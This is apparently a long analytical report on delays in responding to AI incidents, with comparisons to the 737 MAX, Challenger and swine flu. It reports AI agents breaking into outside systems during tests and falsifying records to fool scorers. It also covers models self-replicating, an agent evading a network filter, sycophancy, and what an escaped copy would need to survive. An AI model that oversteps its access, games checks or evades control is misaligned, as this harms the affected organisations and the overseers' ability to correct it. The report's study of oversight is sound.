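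The individual factors behind the intrusion do not look rare. More than a fifth of ExploitGym's tasks have not been solved by any model OpenAI has tried, and the company admits that it is difficult to keep faulty tasks out of its training. OpenAI's agents found several separate flaws in Artifactory within two months. They built message boards both before and after the July rebuild, and METR notes reports of similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents. The point about the protections on commercial products is stronger, but it is less reassuring about laboratories, which deliberately test their most capable models without them.

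A more sceptical reading blames ordinary security weaknesses. In noze's view, the most solid lesson "is not about AI". Agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face because a shared account had far too much power, and other important keys were within reach of machines that outsiders could influence. Better settings would have stopped many of the agents' steps. Even so, the forensic timeline states that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." An organisation can live with such mistakes for years if attackers are slow to find them, but these agents found and combined several in one weekend.

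Schneier asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the main federal law on computer crime, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. A prosecution might fail, because that law mostly covers intentional access and OpenAI did not intend the intrusion. But some form of liability would give companies a stronger reason to stop a doubtful run, as OpenAI could have done on 27 June.

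In the cases METR examined, agents that planned to falsify their records were always trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers. This makes the episode less alarming as a sign of hostility towards people but more worrying as evidence about response time, because OpenAI took eight days to notice agents that were barely hiding from it.

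## Stopping an AI system that has spread beyond its developer

An AI system has spread beyond its developer when at least one working copy runs on computers the developer does not control, such as rented servers or hacked company machines. Every copy of the models behind the July 2026 intrusion ran on OpenAI's own computers, and OpenAI still needed ten days to shut them all down.

A computer needs a model's weights to run a copy of it. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish their models' weights, so other people already run copies of those models and can switch them off. The danger is a copy that keeps running against the wishes of everyone responsible for it.

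### Why one switch is not enough

A company can stop every copy on its own servers with one order, but elsewhere responders have to find each copy and get the machine's owner to act. Any copy they miss may make more. If the number of copies doubles every T days and a sweep leaves a share s of them running, the number is back at its old level after

T × log2(1/s)

days. If copies double daily, removing 99 per cent of them gains 6.6 days, and removing 99.9 per cent gains ten. Responders therefore have to find every copy, or repeat the sweeps so quickly that the survivors cannot make up the losses.

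*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives other reasons why an off switch might fail. People may depend on the system too heavily to turn it off, or may not realise that anything is wrong.

A copy of an AI system running outside its developer's control needs computing power, money, access to the weights and some way to stay hidden. An advanced model runs on expensive chips, most of which sit in data centres whose operators can see who is using them. The copy must either pay to rent chips or use hacked machines, whose owners may notice. A model offered as an online service normally cannot read its own weights, so it would have to steal them first. After that nobody can take them back, so responders have to target the copy's computing power, money and ability to stay hidden. The copy becomes easier to find as it computes and spends more, because it leaves more traces.

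### The evidence on replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the skills they would need to copy themselves. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and keeping their access.

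AISI thinks the models it tested were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. It also thinks a model that cannot do the separate tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. AISI had seen no model try to replicate without being told to.

Because replication takes several steps, a modest improvement in each skill can turn a harmless system into a spreading one. Suppose there are four steps and a model succeeds at each 60 per cent of the time, independently. It completes all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. If each copy makes five attempts before someone shuts it down, it produces 0.65 new copies on average and the population dies out. If the success rate per step rises to 80 per cent, the same five attempts produce about two new copies and the population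 grows. Test scores averaged over separate tasks give little warning of when a system will start to spread.

In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research reported that, in a test, its AI agents had hacked into other machines, copied their own weights onto them and started working copies that could carry on the attack, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that the team thinks this was probably the first demonstration of its kind. The target machines were deliberately vulnerable, whereas real networks often have monitoring and tools that block attacks.

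Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. One critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. Palisade's result is good evidence that models can copy themselves when nobody is defending the machines, but much weaker evidence that the copies would last, because Palisade did not test whether they could stay hidden from a working security team.

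*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". Only two of the studies covered it, and their findings conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it predates Palisade's experiment. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities responsibly. Proving that a model can survive on the open internet, for example, would require releasing one there.

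### Detecting the problem and deciding to act

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found gaps in all three parts of the response.

Detection is difficult because governments and developers do not agree on which abilities are dangerous or which warning signs matter most. Developers do most of the testing themselves, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Escalation is difficult because there is no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a threshold within the company, but not for government intervention. Containment is difficult because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and may fail completely if the system gains control of substantial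 resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory incident reports, regular drills and better tracking of computing power. Most of these would shorten decision latency, but they would do less to speed up detection, which was the longest part of the delay at Three Mile Island and in Ohio in 2003.

Even after officials detect an attack, they may not know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible. If officials wrongly blame a foreign government, they may spend the first days preparing to retaliate and lose the help of a country whose data centres they need to search.

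In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose a warning scale modelled on the methods of intelligence agencies. The scale tracks seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing unintended goals and gradual drift in behaviour.

| Level | What people have observed |
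|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls compromised, corrections ineffective and large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

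A shared scale would help a company and a government compare what they know, but some incidents, such as the July 2026 intrusion, are hard to place on it. The agents were taking a test, which suggests Level 1, but they also broke into a real company, took resources and faked some of their records, which are features of Level 4. Officials could spend hours arguing over which level applies.

The scale also suits a gradual loss of control better than a sudden one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, in which case each level gives people time to prepare for the next. But if a system copied itself to thousands of machines over a weekend, the world could go from Level 2 to Level 5 before anyone had planned a response to Level 3.

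### Matching the response to the threat

Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. A response plan is useful only for the costly ones. He recommends strengthening infrastructure in advance so that regaining control in the others becomes costly instead of impossible. He also distinguishes four situations involving systems that work against human control.

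| | Not yet widely established | Widely established |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly capable** | Recently escaped: still depends on computers that responders can identify | Rogue AI: anticipates countermeasures and may control money or equipment |
| **Less capable** | Nuisance: resists shutdown but is easy to contain | Swarm: many simple copies on cloud servers and home devices, hard to eradicate |

To contain a system, responders cut off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it depends on. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data centre. Class 1 measures shut down cloud regions or parts of the network, or disable robots. Class 2 measures shut down electricity and production on a wide scale, which could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve this class for cases where humanity is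 about to be completely disempowered. Each measure stays in force until responders confirm that the threat is gone.

The less drastic measures work best soon after a system escapes, a window Gruetzemacher describes as short. Class 1 measures assume that authorities can reach the computers involved, which may no longer be true once copies have moved to home devices. Class 2 measures reach further, but nobody should order them without very strong evidence, which he accepts may not come quickly. If officials respond slowly, they are therefore likely to find that Class 1 measures no longer work and that they do not yet have enough evidence to justify Class 2 measures.

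A contained system may also leave behind dormant copies that restart when restrictions are lifted. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a safe mode so they can be checked. The surest remedy is to replace the affected computers and network equipment, or to keep the restrictions indefinitely. He doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had already been close to existential.

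### Global technical options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examined three last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer chose options that a country could, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice.

One way to stop an AI system that has spread beyond its developer is to send other AI systems after it. Vermeer describes a "hunter/killer" that would search for copies and destroy them, and "digital vermin" that would multiply across networks and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another option is to shut down the internet, for example by interfering with the protocols that pass data between networks. A third option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. In 1962, a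 1.4-megaton US test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,450 kilometres away.

| Option | Likely effectiveness | Side effects | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI systems | Unproven; Vermeer is unsure the vermin could compete | May escape control too, or the rogue AI may exploit them | Long: developers would have to design and test them beforehand |
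| Internet shutdown | May slow the spread; a complete shutdown is very difficult | Cuts off payments, services and the responders' own communications | Moderate to long: network operators would need tested plans |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Uncertain; shielded or distant machines may survive | Severe damage to power and communications; other states may think they are under nuclear attack | Short for the weapons, which exist; longer to plan targets and warn other states |

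The preparation times are rough judgements based on what each option requires. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that RAND found none of the three options reliable, and that all of them could cause catastrophic collateral damage.

An internet shutdown is difficult because the network has so many cables and alternative routes, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, which summarizes Vermeer's work. A partial shutdown could still help. If it made the number of copies double every four days instead of every day, responders would have four times as long to find them. But it would not stop copies already running on disconnected machines, and responders would lose much of their own ability to communicate.

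Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter/killer and the vermin would be more useful for clearing up after containment, because neither cuts off a rogue AI's infrastructure immediately. He also thinks a hunter/killer would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. A government that released one could end up with two systems to contain.

### When the failure damages the response

A failure can reduce the capacity to respond to it. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet for about six hours. The outage also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the data centres.

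AI can add to this problem. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical power grid whose operators use an AI assistant to handle incidents. An attacker tampers with documents that the assistant reads, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts the recommendation. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment and makes recovery harder. The scenario resembles the Ohio blackout, where operators trusted a faulty system over their neighbours' phone calls. Thapa and colleagues conclude that strained response capacity makes every other kind of risk worse.

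The effect on the response window can be calculated. Suppose one computer is affected at the start, the number doubles every six hours and responders can handle 1,000. They have about 60 hours. Now suppose that each doubling also destroys a fifth of the remaining capacity, because some of the affected computers belong to the responders. After n doublings, 2^n computers are affected and responders can handle 1,000 × 0.8^n. The window closes when the two are equal, which happens when

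2.5^n = 1,000,

or after about 7.5 doublings. The window has shrunk from 60 hours to 45.

The response may also slow down as phones fail and staff become harder to reach. If shutting off the affected computers takes 24 hours no matter when it begins, responders with a 60-hour window can wait until hour 36 to start. If the shutdown instead takes half an hour longer for every hour that has passed, responders with the 45-hour window have to start by hour 14, because the shutdown then takes 31 hours. Each hour spent waiting for better information uses up an hour and a half of the window, and the information is likely to get worse as monitoring systems fail.

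Responders can limit this effect by keeping radios and paper contact lists that do not depend on the affected network. They also need to agree beforehand who may act if they lose contact with the leadership. Gruetzemacher suggests a shutdown could be the default in extreme cases when nobody can be reached. That would protect against a system that cuts communications on purpose, but an ordinary network failure could then trigger a disaster.

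### The defenders' advantages

Some researchers think this view is too pessimistic, because an escaped system would begin with far fewer resources than the people trying to stop it. It might run on a few thousand chips, whereas cloud companies own millions. Those companies can close accounts and inspect their own machines, and governments can order them to do so. Defenders can also work openly, while the system has to hide. A copy that needs hundreds of expensive chips could not easily move to home computers to avoid detection.

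Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that even a superintelligent system would be bound by the limits of computation and physics. For example, a 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A system that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and greater intelligence would not help unless the system found a flaw in the encryption method. They aim to close off the reliable methods of attack so that the system has to use risky ones, such as persuading people, which may fail or reveal it.

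However, an AI system can steal a key instead of guessing it, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory's signing key. Physical limits protect a computer system only if people also keep the keys out of the attacker's reach, and ordinary organisations often fail at that. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* takes a middle position. It points out that defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence would also stop a criminal or a hostile state using one, which is a good reason to build them even if success is uncertain.

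Defenders also have AI systems, which can search logs and find weaknesses much faster than people. But defenders have to arrange access beforehand, because commercial models may refuse such work, as they did for Hugging Face in July. If defenders rely on the same model that has escaped, their tools may share its faults or be unsafe to use.

Legal authority is strong within one country but weaker across borders. If a tenth of the copies run where the authorities cannot or will not act, removing all the others sets the spread back by only 3.3 doublings. The defenders' advantage in computing power doesn't help until somebody notices the escape. It would help most in the first hours, when the copies are few and still on identifiable servers. Using it in time depends heavily on whether the developer notices its weights leaving and can get a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines that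 same day.

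## Delay between a warning and a decision: the Boeing 737 MAX and AI incidents

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. Five weeks after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the same fault could cause more than 15 further fatal crashes. It let the planes keep flying, and another one crashed three months later. In some AI incidents in 2026, developers took weeks to tell the people affected after learning what their agents had done.

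### From the first crash to the second

The main account of the FAA's decisions is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It is harshly critical of both Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes their own records at length.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose pitched steeply upwards. Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down in that situation. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor, and with the FAA's approval Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

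The FAA responded quickly at first. Nine days after the crash, it sent airlines an emergency order telling pilots to use an existing procedure if the nose kept moving down by itself. An FAA manager had deleted the only mention of MCAS from the draft. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency.

On 3 December FAA staff estimated that, without a redesign of MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life. They had allowed for the emergency order and assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. They expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

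These figures describe a fleet that did not yet exist. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, the estimated 15 crashes would be spread over 144,000 aircraft-years, or one crash for every 9,600. At that rate, with about 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July, the chance of a crash before the fix was about 2 per cent. An official who trusted the estimate could reasonably have thought that grounding the whole fleet was excessive.

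The calculation's weak point was its assumption about pilots. If one in ten had failed to respond correctly, it would have given a risk of about 20 per cent. Boeing had evidence that crews might struggle. FAA guidance allows four seconds to react, but in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA.

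The FAA also had reason to doubt an estimate of one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If Boeing delivered the aircraft at a steady rate, the fleet had flown for only about 170 aircraft-years when the first one crashed. A single crash is weak evidence of a long-run rate, but accepting the estimate meant believing that the emergency order had made the MAX some fifty times safer. The order did not name the faulty system or require any training.

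On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

### The order of the groundings

| Date in March 2019 | Who stopped flying the MAX |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines (its own fleet) |
| 11 | China, then Indonesia about nine hours later |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union, India and others |
| 13 | Canada, the United States and many others |
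| 14 | Japan and others |

On 11 March the FAA told other countries that the MAX could keep flying. On the evening of 12 March it announced that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft." It grounded the aircraft at 3 p.m. the next day. NBC San Diego, reporting on a 2023 review by the US transport department's inspector general, calls the FAA the last major regulator to act, although Japan banned the MAX a day after the FAA did.

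None of these regulators had data from the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders. The European regulator gave its lack of direct access to the investigation as one reason for grounding the 737 MAX, while the FAA treated missing data as a reason to wait. According to The Independent, engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended a grounding because the two crashes looked alike. Airliner Watch (2023) reports that one engineer estimated the risk at 13 times the FAA's standard in a draft analysis, which managers never reviewed because it lacked detailed flight data.

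No MAX crashed during those three days. The fatal delay came earlier, in the 97 days between the FAA's estimate and the second crash. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which raised the fleet to 387 and increased the risk with each delivery.

### What fills the time before a decision

Decision latency has four parts: interpreting the warning, finding a person with the authority to act, weighing the disadvantages of stopping, and carrying out the order.

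For the MAX, interpreting the evidence took longest. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, briefed members of Congress, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". On the morning of 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid flight paths of the two crashed planes, and evidence from the wreckage that the wing flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to switch on. He then told the acting administrator that the fleet had to be grounded.

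The FAA had the authority to ground the aircraft all along, but the risk estimate went to a review board in Seattle. Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate, and the FAA refused to disclose which senior officials had known about it. If he had not studied it, he could not have asked whether 99 pilots in 100 was a sensible assumption.

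The losses from grounding the aircraft were certain, immediate and easy to trace to whoever gave the order, while the harm from letting it keep flying was uncertain. Boeing also made it easier to wait by telling pilots, through one of its officials in late November 2018, that a fix might take about six weeks. A grounding is hard to justify if the repair always seems to be a few weeks away. The US grounding eventually lasted 20 months. There were cheaper options than grounding, such as requiring every crew to practise an MCAS failure in a simulator, but in January 2019 Boeing was still arguing that written material was enough.

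Carrying out the FAA's grounding order was easier than deciding to issue it. About 30 MAX aircraft were in US airspace at the time, and they flew on to their destinations and stayed there. Within five days the whole world fleet was on the ground.

### Normalisation of deviance

People can come to see a warning as ordinary when they repeatedly escape harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* explains, people come to accept a practice that breaks a safety norm because it repeatedly does not lead to disaster.

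On earlier shuttle flights, engineers had openly recorded erosion of the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Managers had once needed proof that a launch was safe, but by the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers who objected to launching in cold weather had to prove that it was unsafe. The managers sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe to fly.

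Their evidence was weaker than it seemed. The Challenger disaster happened on the 25th shuttle flight. If each flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be (24/25)^24, or about 38 per cent. Two dozen successes therefore did not rule out an unacceptably high risk.

Past success also misled people about the MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the system had worked well on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the evening before it crashed, but that crew landed safely, and the airline put it back into service the next morning.

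*The Normalization of Deviance* finds the same process in AI companies, which treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a test run continue after an alert seems to fit this pattern. But the paper's historical cases are all disasters, so they show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. Every large organisation has anomalies, and most are harmless. It helps to check whether anyone has explained why a particular anomaly is harmless or has only noticed that nothing has gone wrong yet.

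### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read parts of program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

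Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Stage | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks in until OpenAI records the incident | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI records it until it emails Services Australia | To 10 September | At least 29 days |
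| Email arrives until staff read it | To 11 September | 35 hours |
| Staff read it until the portal goes offline | To 15 September | 4 days |

Services Australia did not notice the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Detection therefore depended on OpenAI, which found the incident only when it searched billions of old test and training runs.

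OpenAI then kept the information to itself for at least four weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for a full explanation before acting on a warning is a common mistake. OpenAI could tell that the portal had a security weakness without finishing its investigation, and it could not fix the weakness itself. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

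OpenAI also had trouble reaching someone with authority, or did not try very hard. It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The agency took the portal offline the same day its testers confirmed the weakness, but it could perhaps have done so on the Friday when staff read the email. Closing a statistics page for a weekend would have inconvenienced a few researchers, and staff could have checked the claim while the page was down.

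The delay seems to have done little damage here because the agent had not kept its access. If it had left itself a way back in, as agents did at Hugging Face, the four-week delay would have mattered much more.

### Pauses and a shelved release

AI companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. The time from incident to action depends on which incident starts the clock.

| What the company knew | What it did | Time |
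|---|---|---|
| 20 July: OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August | Up to 29 days |
| 20 September: an OpenAI agent in training got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Stopped that run, and by 25 September paused other work in which its most capable models use tools | At most 5 days |
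| Internal tests: GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved the public release planned for October, as the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September | Before release |

OpenAI may have begun the first pause well before announcing it, so 29 days is an upper limit. The five-day figure is also uncertain. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to the incident on 20 September, but the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. If the Associated Press is right, OpenAI took weeks or months to act.

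Shelving the release was probably the least disruptive of these decisions, because no customer depended on the model yet. Withdrawing it a month later would have broken the products that other companies had built on it. Anthropic also halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, after disclosing in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April.

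### Rules that require telling and rules that require stopping

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with delay by setting deadlines for reports.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days after the provider learns of a serious incident; 10 days after a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Providers must correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and authorities can order this |
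| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No power to order a stop, but large developers must follow their own published safety plans |
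| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

All of these deadlines are long compared with the incidents. Even if OpenAI had noticed the first leak from Hugging Face immediately, a 72-hour report would have been due 14 hours after the attack ended, and a 24-hour report about six hours after the agents first gained administrator access. The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI learned of this one days after the attack had ended.

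A report can still help others protect themselves. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But these laws send reports to regulators in Europe, California or New York, none of which runs the Australian portal. The laws might also not have covered the case. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model's deception of its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

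The FAA could ground the 737 MAX within hours by issuing one order, because no airliner may fly without its approval. AI developers in the United States need no such approval to train or release a model. California's requirement that developers follow their own safety plans comes closest to a stopping rule. A developer that has promised to pause under certain conditions risks a fine if it continues, but the requirement also gives developers a reason to promise less.

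### When waiting would have been better

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and tests suggested that more than 200 others had caught it. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On 13 March the head of the US disease control agency recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme 11 days later.

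The virus did not spread beyond the base and the pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people were vaccinated after vaccinations began on 1 October. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all.

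Officials were right not to wait for certainty in March, because vaccine makers needed months to produce enough doses. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the US government in 1978, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. Production was urgent, but the government could have stored the doses until the virus appeared somewhere else. By October it had seven months of evidence that the virus was not spreading.

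Officials made a similar mistake in the swine flu programme and with the MAX, although the two cases seem to teach opposite lessons. They made one decision early and did not settle what evidence would change it. In 1976 they kept vaccinating although no outbreak appeared, and in 2019 the FAA let the MAX keep flying although its estimate depended on an untested assumption about pilots.

### Deciding before the event

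At a meeting of vaccine advisers in March 1976, the public health specialist Russell Alexander asked what evidence would justify moving from stockpiling the vaccine to using it. Nobody gave him a clear answer. A clear answer would have set an advance trigger, a rule agreed beforehand about which observation leads to which action. For example, officials might have agreed to start vaccinating when doctors confirmed that the virus was spreading at a second site.

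A trigger lets people do the slow work before it becomes urgent. They can argue about the evidence, decide who has authority and accept the losses before they know who will bear them. When an event occurs, they only have to check whether it meets the trigger's condition. Triggers also include exchanges' circuit breakers and instructions to staff, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

In December 2018, the FAA could have decided to require simulator training for MAX crews unless Boeing had a tested fix by the end of January. A company testing AI agents could pause a test for a day whenever an agent enters a system outside its task, and require a named person outside the project to approve the restart. This rule would be easy to check, and a false alarm would cause little delay.

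Developers resist stronger triggers for pausing because competitors may not stop when they do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its rivals. The worry about competitors is reasonable, because a pause by the most careful company could leave development to less careful ones. But a rule that applies only to a company with a significant lead would probably not apply in a close race, when the pressure to ignore warnings is greatest. A trigger that binds every developer would remove the worry about competitors, and only governments can impose one.

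Governments have mostly declined to adopt binding rules for stopping dangerous AI models. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law leaves out the ban. Politicians dislike being bound to a costly action in circumstances they cannot foresee, and they may be blamed more for a needless shutdown than for a disaster that everyone failed to prevent.

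They also have a better reason, which is that a trigger must measure something that predicts serious harm, and nobody yet knows which measurements of an AI system do. China's 2016 rule for halting share trading had a precise threshold, but it probably encouraged investors to sell faster. A trigger based on a test score could fail differently, if developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Triggers based on events, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, are harder to game. But they act only after the first harm, so they suit harms that start small, like the Medicare break-in, much better than failures that are catastrophic the first time.

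## Which AI harms can be undone, and what keeping them reversible is worth

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to its GPT-4o model and fully withdrew it within five days. Two years earlier, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet, and nobody can withdraw them. People can reasonably take more risks with a technology if they can reverse mistakes, and economists have methods for estimating the value of being able to do so.

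### A withdrawn update and a leaked model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company gives the dates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

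OpenAI could roll back the model because every copy ran on its own servers and it had kept the old version. But the rollback could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice. If one in 100,000 of the 500 million users had acted on bad advice with serious results, that would be 5,000 people.

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers it approved one by one. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan and the model spread by torrent, according to CyberScoop. People who download a file by torrent also supply it to others. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first time a major technology company's private AI model had leaked to the public. Meta sent copyright notices to try to get copies taken down, but removing a link does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with the weights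 can also retrain the model for a purpose its developer would have refused.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights was permanent, but it seems to have done little damage. LLaMA was weak by later standards, and Meta chose to publish the weights of its successor in July 2023. A leak of the weights of a model that was very good at breaking into computers would be just as permanent and far more serious.

### When users don't want the change reversed

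OpenAI had much more trouble removing GPT-4o itself. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o away from most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. The protest was still enough to change the company's decision. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen even if the model has no aim of protecting itself.

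OpenAI removed the April update to GPT-4o after less than a week. By August, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Wu analysed almost 62,000 posts and concluded that a technically newer model does not necessarily replace the old one for its users. People build habits around a model, and the longer they use it, the more they lose when it is withdrawn.

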